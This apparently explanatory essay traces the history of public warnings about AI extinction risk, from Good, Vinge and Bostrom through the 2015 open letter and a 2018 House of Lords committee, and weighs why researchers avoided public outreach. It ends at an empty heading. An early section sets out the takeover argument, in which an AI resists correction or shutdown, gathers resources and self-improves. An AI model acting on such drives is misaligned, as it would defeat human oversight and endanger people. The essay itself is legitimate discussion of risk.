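# Public warnings about AI extinction risk: their history, and the effect of the AI industry's earlier outreach

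## What is being claimed about the timing of the warnings?

Some researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone. For years they discussed the idea mostly among themselves, in philosophy papers and on specialist blogs. Since 2023, they and several advocacy groups have presented it to newspapers, parliaments and the public on a much larger scale. Technology companies lobby and advertise to the same audiences. People who take the danger seriously now disagree about whether the public warnings started too late.

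Gabriel Alfour makes the complaint most bluntly. According to the podcast Clearer Thinking, he co-founded the AI safety start-up Conjecture in 2022 and advises the campaign group ControlAI. His February 2026 essay *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* accuses the people who study AI dangers, and those who fund them, of "being 10 years too late in informing the public and the elites" about extinction. (Elites here are legislators, officials, senior journalists and others who decide or frame policy.) He adds that the companies got a head start, and that people are now hearing of the danger for the first time, with no groundwork to build on. He blames habit more than conspiracy. He thinks that for a decade the community rewarded technical research, jobs on company safety teams and think-tank work on milder topics as respectable alternatives to saying plainly what it feared.

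Alfour has an interest in this claim, since his essay also argues for the ControlAI programme that he designed and has struggled to fund. That doesn't make him wrong, but he asserts the history in three sentences and documents none of it.

### Why some people expect extinction and others don't

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all of them. Extinction risk is the possibility that AI causes the death of all humans. Existential risk also includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control or lose humanity's prospects. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) complain in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that writers on both sides blur these terms, often using "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. This makes the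 history harder to date, because an official who attended a talk on "catastrophic risk" may never have heard anyone mention extinction.

Swoboda and colleagues set out the usual reasoning. Nobody knows how to specify what an AI should aim for, and a slightly wrong specification can go very badly, as it did for King Midas, whose wish turned his food to gold. Whatever goal the AI ends up with, it will help to stay switched on, keep that goal unchanged, gather resources and become more capable, which the literature calls instrumental convergence. An AI that can improve its own design might then pass human ability quickly, because each improvement makes the next one easier, an idea that I. J. Good published in 1965. When people notice that the system isn't doing what they meant and try to correct it, it has reason to resist, and by then it plans and persuades better than they do. The AI need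 not hate anyone to cause extinction, because pursuing its goals would leave no room for human survival. Extinction could also happen without superintelligence, if somebody used AI to design a pathogen and released it.

Critics dispute different steps. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, argues that scaling up language models won't be nearly enough to produce superintelligence, and he treats self-improvement as a trope that futurists have promoted since the 1960s. Steven Pinker's answer to an all-powerful doomsday computer is not to build one, and others point out that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity and chips. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that the safety community offers no standard argument or single text for an opponent to answer. Other critics object mainly to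 the attention that extinction gets. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, calls the scenario very unlikely and says it draws focus away from what matters now. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru sees it as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. AlgorithmWatch objects to the resources involved, citing the $336 million that the funder Open Philanthropy has directed to research on aligning AI with human goals.

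Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the charge that the extinction debate distracts from other AI problems, partly because politicians kept legislating about deepfakes and similar issues during that debate. One co-author works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk. The finding is about where attention goes, so it can't show that the risk is real.

AI optimists and pessimists mostly want the same outcome. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, then compared the two groups. On existential risk, about two-thirds of the root disagreements concerned causes or forecasts, and only about a ninth concerned values. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects capabilities to arrive gradually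 with countermeasures keeping pace, while Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible. Guests on one podcast are an unusual sample, but the finding matters for the dispute about timing because it means that a warning of extinction relies on a contested forecast rather than an established fact.

### The organisations

Eight names recur, five of them research or advocacy groups and three of them companies.

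- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, is the base of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who did as much as anyone to shape the extinction argument and who, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, turned hard towards the public only recently.
- The Future of Life Institute, which dates from 2014 in the *Timeline of AI safety*, issued the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development.
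- The Center for AI Safety published the 2023 statement on extinction risk that company heads and prominent academics signed.
- ControlAI briefs legislators in person, with the aim of building common knowledge of AI risks, as its policy adviser García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes it.
- PauseAI organises street protests; its largest up to that point, in London in February 2026, drew around 300 people, by the count in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*.
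- DeepMind has belonged to the Google group since 2014. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in 2010 with the explicit goal of creating AGI, as Salon (2024) reports.
- OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started as a nonprofit in 2015 and gives its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, in OpenAI's own account.
- Anthropic makes the Claude models. Dario Amodei quit OpenAI to found it, a step that henryaj, in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, counts among the ironies of the field.

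### Three claims in one

Alfour's lateness claim has three parts: advocates informed people about ten years late, companies had a head start, and audiences were unprepared as a result. Any of these could be true without the others, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Ten years before the essay is early 2016, so the charge of lateness must be that advocates already had the argument by then and some means of spreading it, but didn't. Strategy memos, funding decisions or recollections showing that people chose to stay quiet would support the charge, while a record of plain and repeated warnings to newspapers and governments from those years would count against it. Scattered warnings are easy to find. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* was a bestseller. In 2017 Elon Musk urged a room of US governors to regulate AI, which Gregory revisits in *How Fear Fueled the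 Race to Build Artificial Intelligence*. The journalist Dylan Matthews heard about AI at a 2015 conference of effective altruists, a movement that tries to do good by calculation, but didn't believe what he heard. He has since changed his mind, as he explains in *The AI people have been right a lot*, and henryaj reports his admission that he had dismissed the idea because it was weird. So at least one senior journalist heard the argument in good time, and it made no difference. But a book, a speech and a conference don't amount to a campaign, and a fairer test is whether anyone kept repeating the warnings.

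The head start is harder to define, because Alfour could mean a lead in building the technology or a lead in reaching the people who might regulate it. There is little doubt about a lead in building, since DeepMind had been working towards AGI since 2010. The timing question depends on the lead in industry outreach, meaning the publicity, lobbying, testimony and advice that AI and technology companies direct at the public or elites. Lobbying registers, ministers' diaries and hearing transcripts would confirm the claim if they showed companies shaping officials' view of AI before advocates arrived. They would undermine it if the companies had spent those years on tax and privacy, or had been warning officials themselves. The last possibility is plausible, since Musk was funding OpenAI when he spoke to the governors. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports more than 530 ministerial-level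 meetings in the UK for AI companies and their allies, who outnumbered every other voice by 8.7 to 1. These totals can't settle the timing question alone, because they show who has access but not when they got it.

Old opinion polls can show how much groundwork had been laid, by measuring how many people had considered the danger before 2023. The further claim that unprepared people respond worse has to be tested with experiments. Psychologists call it primacy when the first message heard has more influence, and recency when the last one does. If recency is stronger, earlier messages do little to weaken a late warning. People may also have been less unprepared than the claim assumes. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) recalls a period a few years earlier when extinction seemed to be all that anyone in AI wanted to discuss,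 after which everybody moved on. On that account, plenty of people in 2026 were hearing the warning for a second time.

Alfour's own evidence weakens his claim. He reports that 112 of the more than 150 UK lawmakers ControlAI briefed have backed its campaign, and he calls persuasion the easiest step. If legislators can be persuaded that readily without earlier groundwork, the lack of it can't have harmed their judgement much. He could reasonably reply that the delay gave companies time to build, but that is a smaller claim than the one he made.

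### Informing and persuading

Informing people of a danger means making sure they know about it and know who believes in it, while persuading them means getting them to believe in it too and give it some weight. Alfour divides a campaign into attention, information, persuasion and action. By persuasion he means getting people to care, which in his experience they do as soon as they know about the danger. He says other organisations worried instead about the Overton window, the range of positions that someone can voice in politics without losing standing. He thinks they were solving the wrong problem, since most politicians had never heard of AGI.

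*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* offers a finer scale for policymakers, which rises from being aware that serious people think there is a big problem to being convinced, then engaged, then a champion. A commenter on Alfour's essay drew a similar distinction more sharply, arguing that awareness may be enough for signing a vague statement, but that a law that stops companies from making a lot of money requires legislators who accept the underlying worldview. If a politician had never heard of AGI in 2024, that is good evidence that nobody had informed him, but it doesn't show whether he would have been convinced in 2016, when the forecast looked far less plausible to most people.

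It also matters which audience heard the warnings late. Elites are few enough to brief one at a time, and they can change rules directly. The public influences policy largely through salience, which is how much weight people give an issue relative to others, as distinct from what they believe about it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, point out that people broadly favour strong AI regulation in surveys but rank AI low among the problems facing them, and that elites and institutions tend to decide low-salience issues. Advocates could therefore have reached the right officials on time without having the public behind them. Some think a public movement is a bad idea even now. The commentator Anton Leicht told Transformer that a badly run one could ruin the field's two best assets, its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation.

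### Rival diagnoses

One rival account reverses Alfour's chronology, claiming that the warnings came too early and that the people they alarmed built the technology. Transformer credits Bostrom's book with partly motivating the founding of OpenAI. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who became one of its founders, wrote to Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost definitely impossible, so someone other than Google had better do it first (Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message). In *What just happened?*, a former OpenAI researcher makes a similar charge against safety researchers, saying their work helped all three leading companies advance. As henryaj concedes, no one knows what would have happened without them. This account also only partly rebuts Alfour's, because the early listeners were founders, investors and engineers, and the warning may have reached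 people able to build AI years before it reached most of those able to regulate it.

Others blame the message. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages about several aspects of AI on 1,063 respondents. Messages about extinction did worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children did best. Two of the authors work for the Seismic Foundation, and the paper relies on the foundation's earlier research, so independent replication would be welcome. If the paper is right, starting public warnings in 2016 would have meant ten more years of a message that doesn't mobilise people.

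An early warning also doesn't help much if the audience distrusts the speaker. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, compared the situation to one in which people terribly worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies; an outsider would suspect that something had gone wrong. Until quite recently, most academics dismissed the field as "very fringe", the AI professor David Krueger says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*.

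The last diagnosis is that timing mattered less than money. Leading the Future, a network of pro-AI political action committees, has reported raising more than $75 million and claims $140 million, according to Transformer. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, by a technology founder, cites a study of nearly 1,800 US policy questions in which the wishes of average citizens had almost no independent effect on what government did. It argues that money prevails while an issue is technical and gets little public attention, but loses influence once votes depend on the issue. On that view, an earlier warning would have helped only if it had made the issue prominent enough to decide elections.

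## Who warned of extinction before 2023, and who heard them?

People have worried about losing control of computers since the early days of computer science, according to a House of Lords Library briefing on AI. A man who was trying to build the technology gave one of the clearest early accounts of the danger.

### Papers, essays and an institute with other plans

In a 1965 paper, the British mathematician I. J. Good called runaway machine self-improvement an "intelligence explosion". *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) quotes his conclusion that the first machine to far surpass people at every intellectual task would be "the last invention that man need ever make", as long as it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. That condition is the passage's only warning, and Good doesn't say there what to do if the machine is not docile.

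Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, was blunter. His 1993 essay popularised the word "singularity" for the point at which technological progress becomes too fast to follow. In it he warned that the "physical extinction of the human race" was possible if nobody could prevent or confine the singularity. Others who expected a singularity were optimistic, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who dated it to 2045 and was much more confident than Vinge that people would keep control.

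The astronomer Martin Rees discussed both men in *Our Final Century*, his 2003 book about threats to civilisation. He put them at or beyond the edge of "the visionary fringe", and compared belief in a coming singularity to belief in the Rapture. Even a well-known scientist who was warning general readers about catastrophe kept his distance from the best-known writers on runaway AI. Burden thinks this was perfectly reasonable at the time, because the early arguments had no formal framework and no observations behind them. An advocate meeting a minister in 2003 could have explained the reasoning but could not have pointed to a machine that did anything alarming.

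Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build advanced AI safely. It might otherwise have become the first campaign group. Yudkowsky already saw the danger. In what he called the default scenario, the first AI able to rewrite itself would potentially have "nearly absolute physical power over our world". But he seems to have believed then that people could control a superintelligence if they made it friendly. His answer was a better design, so for some of its early years the institute had no reason to ask anybody to stop building advanced AI. It later gave up trying to hasten advanced AI and turned to the safety problem, though Burden can't establish when. In 2012 it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

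Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and gave the argument its most famous illustration. Someone tells a superintelligence to make as many paperclips as possible, and it turns the Earth and its inhabitants into a paperclip factory while preventing anyone from interfering. Asking for exactly a million paperclips doesn't help, because the machine can never be completely sure it has counted correctly and so has a reason to turn the planet into equipment for recounting. Bostrom also argued that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, in reply to the hope that a cleverer machine would be kinder. The paperclip story worked well in lecture rooms, but it was also easy to laugh at. According to Burden, the writers of this period concentrated on showing how hard the problem was.

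In 2009, a panel of computer scientists assessed the fear that people might lose control of intelligent machines. Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman chaired the panel for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The panel's meeting at Asilomar made the front page of a newspaper. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes the panel's conclusion that it was "overall skeptical of the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors". The panel doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion or a large-scale loss of control. Any official who read about the fear and asked the experts would have learned that they didn't share it.

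### Famous voices and a careful letter

The audience for these warnings grew a great deal in 2014. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought the previous decade's arguments together, and Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it. Burden suggests that the publicity may have contributed to the surge of research and funding that followed. Stephen Hawking, probably the most famous scientist alive, told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". SCL's *AI*, an article on the website of a British society for technology lawyers, repeats the line and reports that Musk called AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons. A Guardian headline quoted Musk calling AI "our biggest existential threat".

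These warnings were prominent and explicit, and they included a call for regulation. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) cites the Guardian article as an example of people suggesting that government should regulate AI development to prevent existential threats. Musk was still asking for regulation in 2017, though in vague terms, when he addressed the US governors, who had the power to act on his request.

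The Future of Life Institute published an open letter in January 2015, after a private conference where AI leaders met researchers from other fields (Ó hÉigeartaigh, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, 2015). Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, helped pay for the conference. The early signatories included all three founders of DeepMind, the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and several Google staff, as well as Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Hawking and Musk (CSER, *Open Letter for Robust AI Research*, 2015).

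The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), doesn't mention extinction. Its signatories wrote that AI's potential benefits were huge, and that it was important to research how to obtain them "while avoiding potential pitfalls". Russell, Dietterich and colleagues (2015), who reprinted the letter in *AI Magazine*, ask nothing of governments there. They end by calling such research "both important and timely" and saying that scientists could start on it at once.

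Journalists reintroduced the danger in their coverage. CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* reported that more than 1,000 people had signed a letter about AI "developing beyond human control". Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, lists coverage by the BBC, the Telegraph, the Independent and CNBC, among others. The letter eventually collected 11,251 signatures.

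The letter reached many people but didn't mention what some of its signatories feared. Including those fears would probably have shortened the list of signatories, since it's hard to imagine that many company scientists signing a statement that their work might kill everyone. Yampolskiy later cited this letter, along with one about autonomous weapons and a set of AI principles, as evidence of a broad consensus that the world should devote resources to AI risks. The signatures show support for safety research, but not how many signatories thought extinction was a serious possibility, because nobody asked them.

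### Thirty years of the New York Times

Fast, at Stanford, and Horvitz, at Microsoft, tried to measure what newspaper readers had been hearing about AI. Horvitz had already taken part in the debate, chairing the sceptical panel in 2009 and signing the 2015 letter. The two researchers collected every article that the New York Times published between January 1986 and May 2016, more than 3 million in all, and extracted the paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", which came to just over 8,000. Three paid workers read each paragraph, rated its attitude to AI's future on a five-point scale from pessimistic to optimistic, and marked which hopes and concerns it expressed from a fixed list. The list included "loss of control", with the example of Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films.

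AI coverage rose steeply from late 2009. A growing share of it mentioned loss of control, and by the end of the thirty years Fast and Horvitz studied, that share was more than triple its 1980s level. "Doomsday" was among the keywords most strongly associated with articles about AI from 2010 to 2015. But Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions of losing control in all thirty years, fewer than eight a year on average. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the same period.

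Even 231 may be too high. Because many concerns were rare, Fast and Horvitz accepted a label if just one of three workers had chosen it. When they tested this rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, it caught every relevant paragraph, but about a fifth of the paragraphs it caught were irrelevant. Requiring two votes removed all the irrelevant paragraphs but also lost 41 per cent of the relevant ones. The loss-of-control category is also a poor match for extinction, because it could include a paragraph about the plot of a film, while a singularity that replaces or kills people had a separate label.

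The upward trend looks more reliable than the totals. Fast and Horvitz trained a classifier on their labelled paragraphs and ran it over Reddit posts that mentioned artificial intelligence. Fear of losing control also rose in those posts between 2010 and 2015, though Reddit users and Times readers aren't the whole public.

The data end within months of the point from which Alfour counts his ten years, so they give a fair idea of how much groundwork existed then, at least in one newspaper that politicians read. A regular reader would have come across the idea that people might lose control of AI only rarely, though more often than before, among many articles about self-driving cars and better medical diagnosis.

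### A committee that had heard it all

In June 2017 the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the British Parliament, set up a committee on artificial intelligence. Its members had several opportunities to learn about superintelligence. Bostrom was one of three witnesses at their first hearing, and Simon Beard, a researcher at CSER, sent written evidence. The peers visited DeepMind in London, and in Cambridge they met academics who study the risks AI may pose over the coming decades. They heard 57 witnesses and received 223 written submissions.

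*AI in the UK* (2018), a report by the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, described many hopes and fears about AI as "out of kilter with reality". It said the committee had discussed machines that far surpass human abilities, and had concluded that the real risks and opportunities were "far more mundane, yet still pressing".

Their reasoning matters for the lateness claim. Early in the report, they define "artificial intelligence" as narrow systems, which do one kind of task, unless they state otherwise. They justify this by saying that there had been "little to no progress" towards AGI, citing Michael Wooldridge, the head of computer science at Oxford, who had appeared at the same hearing as Bostrom. Their task was to advise on economic, ethical and social implications, so it isn't surprising that they chose a computer scientist's account of existing machines over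 a philosopher's argument about future ones.

Other witnesses told the committee that Hollywood and sensational journalism had given the public an unduly dark view of AI, and that talk of superintelligence drew attention away from immediate problems. For the complaint about superintelligence, the committee's footnotes cite two academics, John Naughton and Toby Walsh. Some witnesses connected with AI development feared that the public might turn against the technology as it had turned against genetically modified crops. But the committee also heard that developers had caused much of the confusion by exaggerating what AI could do. Sarah O'Connor of the Financial Times partly explained the media's interest by saying that a headline with robots or AI in it was guaranteed to double the number of clicks.

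The peers' report does mention the institutes that worried about extinction, but on a different subject. In February 2018, research centres including Bostrom's institute and CSER had published a joint report with OpenAI and others on malicious uses of AI, and the peers cite it in a footnote about fraudulent emails. The emails were a real problem, and the citation was legitimate. But it shows that when people whose main fear was extinction addressed officials on a nearer and more respectable topic, that topic could be what the officials remembered.

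Nothing in the main conclusions of the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence would have slowed the development of AGI. The peers thought blanket regulation of AI inappropriate at that stage. They proposed an ethical code for the industry and a global summit by the end of 2019 to agree on a common framework. Rutland reports in *UK can 'lead way on ethical AI'* that one of the code's principles was that AI should never have the "autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people". A person worried about superintelligence would agree with that principle, but it includes no method for achieving it. The committee ceased to exist when it published its report, so there was no standing group of peers to return to the question as the technology changed.

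The Lords debated the report that November, and Hansard (2018), the official record of Parliament, includes the chairman's account of the committee's position. Lord Clement-Jones described a media background of "lurid forecasts of doom and destruction" on one side and blind optimism on the other. He said the members were "certainly not of the school of Elon Musk", but they weren't blind optimists either, and they believed that people could avoid or reduce the risks. The SCL article, apparently by one of the members, describes a similar background, contrasting Musk and Hawking with a former Microsoft executive who trusted the market to solve everything. The famous warnings had therefore reached these peers, who saw them as one extreme and wanted a position somewhere in the middle.

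Peers also raised DeepMind in the debate, but in their opening speeches they asked about patient records rather than the company's aim of creating AGI. A London hospital trust had given DeepMind access to the data of 1.6 million patients, the Information Commissioner had ruled that the deal did not comply with data protection law, and Google was now absorbing DeepMind's health business. Lord Hollick asked what had happened to an undertaking that the business would stay with DeepMind in London. These were good questions, backed by identifiable victims and a regulator's ruling, and people warning of extinction in 2018 had nothing comparable to show legislators.

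Rees, by then a peer himself, called the report "timely and balanced" in *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate* (2018) and described AI as still at the "baby stage". The clearest protest came from outside Parliament, where the think tank The Entrepreneurs Network objected in its commentary *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018) that the peers had passed over superintelligence. It asked sarcastically what sort of fantasist would fear such machines, then brought up Hawking.

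### The quieter years, 2018 to 2022

In these years the warnings became much quieter. Some of the evidence is indirect and comes from people who wanted more discussion. In June 2020, Critch and Krueger wrote in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. Researchers use these agendas to tell each other what to work on, and Critch and Krueger had reviewed several on AI safety, including one on aligning superintelligence.

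Critch and Krueger offered some reasons for this. Computer scientists weren't in the habit of writing about the harm their work might do. Most research that could help prevent extinction was also useful for smaller problems, so researchers tended to explain their work in terms of those. And the idea had first become popular as a science-fiction trope, and the heavy use of that trope in recent press coverage had put off some academics. If that last point is right, the publicity of 2014 and 2015 may have made the subject harder to discuss seriously. But Critch and Krueger don't test this, and they were writing for fellow researchers. They say explicitly that they aren't trying to argue that AI is likely to cause an existential catastrophe.

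AI researchers did not altogether dismiss the possibility of extinction. Critch and Krueger cite a 2016 survey of people who had published at a leading machine-learning conference. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent probability to an outcome as bad as human extinction if machines came to outperform people at every task. Almost half of respondents wanted society to give more priority to research on minimising AI's risks.

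People who did speak up were often mocked. Yampolskiy's 2021 survey of scepticism about AI risk lists labels that critics had used for the concern or for those who voiced it, including "crypto-religious", "technopanic", "Terminator-like fantasies" and "AI weenies". He is committed to one side of the argument and compares his opponents to people who deny climate change, so his sample isn't neutral. But critics did use these insults, and most of them amount to calling the speaker a crank. A legislator who had never thought about superintelligence could conclude from them that it was embarrassing to ask about.

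Some discussion continued in this period. Another Lords committee, the Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning, called Beard from CSER as one of four witnesses at a session on technology, according to the transcript. Researchers were also still willing to talk when asked. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) interviewed 30 AI professionals in 2021 and 27 more in 2023, and they describe the two rounds as falling before and after the surge of public interest.

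### Were the warnings missing, or just unsuccessful?

If Alfour means that nobody informed the public and the elites in time, he is wrong. By early 2016, Hawking and Musk had plainly warned of extinction, Bostrom's book had sold widely, and the fear was appearing more often in the New York Times. A year and a half later, a parliamentary committee opened its hearings with Bostrom present. Its members had heard of the idea of superintelligent machines and decided that it wasn't what they should worry about.

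Alfour's claim is much stronger if he means that nobody ran a campaign. The prominent warnings came in bursts, each tied to a book, an interview or a letter, and the speakers then went back to their other work. Musk had rocket and car companies to run. The Future of Life Institute was "a volunteer-run research organisation" when it published the 2015 letter, according to CIO, so it probably had little capacity to follow up with legislators. Bostrom and Beard gave evidence to committees that had asked for it. None of these warnings came with a programme of visits to lawmakers like the one ControlAI runs now. There may have been more private contact than the public record shows, but Alfour's claim isn't about private conversations.

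The early demands were also vague. Yudkowsky first wanted a safe design, the signatories of the 2015 letter wanted research, and Musk wanted regulation of some kind. By contrast, in a Lords speech in January 2026, recorded in Hansard's *AI Systems* (2026), a hereditary peer made three requests that a minister could accept or refuse. He asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence poses an extinction threat, to prevent anyone from developing it on British soil, and to champion an international agreement prohibiting it. He said he had first spoken on the subject in the House in his twenties, after reading a book called *The Silicon Idol*. He had been raising the concern in Parliament for a very long time, and until recently it seems to have made little difference.

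A proper campaign in 2018, with visits to the committee's members, might have got superintelligence more than a few paragraphs, but it's harder to see how it would have changed their minds. An Oxford computer scientist had told them that AGI had made almost no progress, and campaigners had no system to point to that would have made him look wrong. The peers lacked a reason to believe the forecast, and they wouldn't necessarily have had one if advocates had started earlier. Even after ChatGPT and the publicity of 2023, a Lords committee that examined large language models concluded that the apocalyptic concerns were exaggerated, according to SCL. It did accept that nobody could rule out a catastrophe.

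## Why did many researchers who feared extinction avoid the public?

Many of the people who could have run a public campaign about AI risk thought it was a bad idea. In August 2017, a blogger asked whether people working on AI safety should try to reach the public, and the answers were mostly discouraging. *Some Answers about Policy Outreach on Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports the predominant view in the field, which was that only research was useful for now and "even outreach to elites should wait".

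One blogger's impression is weak evidence, but later recollections agree with it. Katja Grace, who surveys machine-learning researchers, had talked for years with people who feared extinction. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, December 2022), she recalls that they were careful not to speed AI up, but dismissed the idea of trying to slow it down and then stopped thinking about it. She agrees with another writer that slowing AI down was close to a taboo topic, though she says she only knows her own corner of a large community. Alfour is therefore right that people chose to stay quiet, but some of their reasons were better than he acknowledges.

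### A small team with a hard problem

For most of its history, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expected to prevent extinction by solving a technical problem. At first it tried to hasten advanced AI, because its founders assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. It turned to safety around 2003, according to MIRI (2024). From about 2006 to 2012 it mainly built a community of people concerned with existential risk. It then turned to the mathematical theory of how an intelligent agent should reason, and in 2017 to research that involved more engineering. When it did outreach, it mostly looked for people who might do technical work.

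Researchers did consider persuading the public. *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a strategy series on the forum LessWrong, mentions "raising awareness of safety concerns" alongside "forming a Friendly AI team", which would build a safe superintelligence itself. The team looked more promising to anyone who expected an unknown programmer to make a sudden breakthrough. In *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?*, a LessWrong discussion from 2023, commenters recalled that people in the early 2000s thought insight mattered far more than resources, and usually imagined a bright individual building AI in his basement. In that scenario, legislators could do little to stop him, so there was little point in alarming voters.

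Researchers kept to this strategy well after this picture was out of date. By 2017, when MIRI began its last big research push, the obvious candidates to build AGI were DeepMind and OpenAI rather than someone working alone. Nate Soares wrote in December 2020 that the push had "largely failed", since neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort.

Grace thinks people never fairly compared technical work with public persuasion. People in her circles saw enormous technical difficulty as a reason to work harder, but they took the difficulty of persuading the public as a reason not to try. She says that if Yudkowsky had taken the same attitude to the technical problem in 2005, he would have given up.

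The blogger's 2017 correspondents had a simpler objection. Nobody knew how to make advanced AI safe, so they had nothing to ask governments to require. They compared the situation to working on climate change in 1900. That was a fair point about policy, and MIRI didn't have a settled demand either. But the comparison also implied a long wait, and ChatGPT came out five years later. The blogger had suggested in 2017 that it might be worth preparing for when superintelligence was near.

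### Would newspapers garble it?

The Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, formally adopted a theory of communication in 2017. *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* ranks channels by how much of an idea's nuance survives. A forwarded email arrives unchanged, unlike a message whispered down a line of people. A good channel, such as a long conversation, can carry many ideas in depth, lets the listener reply, and reaches people in a setting where they might change their minds. A political argument on Twitter meets none of these conditions.

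The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Models of Community Building* uses "earning to give" as a cautionary example. This is the advice that some people should take a well-paid job and donate much of the money. The full version considers who would otherwise take the job and what else the person could do well, but newspapers ran headlines such as "Join Wall Street. Save the world." The paper also draws on work by the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, who separated how much people know about an idea from how favourably they feel towards it. He argued that publicity that makes an idea famous without making it attractive can win supporters quickly but reduce the number who will ever support it. The paper concludes that all this "pulls away" from the mass media and towards personal contact and detailed writing. *Revisiting EA's media policy* suggests that this had been the unofficial policy well before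 2017, and criticises people for adopting it without discussing the trade-offs.

The fidelity model is about effective altruism in general and may not fit AI risk well. "Earning to give" becomes bad advice without its conditions, but a headline can convey fairly accurately that companies are building something that might kill everyone and that nobody knows how to control it. When journalists added the danger back into their coverage of the 2015 open letter, they arguably gave readers a more accurate idea of what some of the signatories feared.

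How much harm a garbled message does also depends on what advocates want. Grace points out that public dislike can hold back genetic engineering even if few people understand the technology, and that uninformed regulations routinely slow things down unintentionally. If the aim is just to slow AI, a crude message may be enough. Advocates who want lawmakers to require a particular test before a company releases a model need those lawmakers to understand much more.

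One commenter in the 2023 LessWrong discussion blamed condescension. Films like *Terminator* had already convinced most people he talked to that building a godlike machine was a stupid idea. He said insiders knew the films got the details wrong, and corrected those details in long posts that outsiders couldn't follow. Another commenter thought the community was right to avoid popular writing, because the basic argument is easy to accept and its enthusiasts would have spoiled it by adding their theories about decision-making and consciousness.

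### Could a warning work as an advertisement?

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) gave the fear of publicity a name, "attention hazard". Such a hazard exists when merely drawing attention to a powerful idea increases the risk, even if the idea is already public. For example, an enemy has too many possible ways of doing harm to examine them all, but if his targets keep discussing their defences against viral attacks, they show him where to look. Bostrom allowed that even thinking about existential risk might do more harm than good, though he hoped it didn't.

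Anyone who argues that a superintelligence could take over the world is also telling ambitious people how much power they might get by controlling one. *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, a LessWrong post whose author thought governments might well build AGI first, advised against popularising the idea of an arms race too openly, "lest we accelerate the race". According to Transformer, people in the field more generally believed they should work as quietly as possible to avoid setting off a race.

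OpenAI is the best evidence that these researchers were right to worry. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* partly motivated its founding, and according to Transformer, the wider "doomer" canon also inspired Altman. A commenter in the 2023 LessWrong discussion observed that OpenAI was one of the plans for dealing with AI risk that people had actually carried out, and that it made AI arrive sooner.

OpenAI was founded a year after the book appeared, but that doesn't prove that the warnings caused the race. In his 2015 message to Musk, Altman said he worried that Google would get there first. A rich technologist who disliked Google's lead would have had a reason to fund a rival even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction. The book can't have prompted DeepMind's founding, which came four years before it. If earlier warnings played any part, they probably reached the founders through the small circle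 of people who discussed such risks at the time.

Altman and Musk didn't need a mass campaign to learn about superintelligence, because they were already close to the people discussing it. The community spoke mainly to clever and well-connected technologists, so the idea reached the people most able to act on it but not many of those who might have restrained them. A mass campaign could have drawn in even more founders and investors, but it would also have reached regulators. Bostrom warned that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire. Three years later he published a bestseller on superintelligence, so he presumably thought the benefits of attention outweighed the hazard.

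### Looking like a crank

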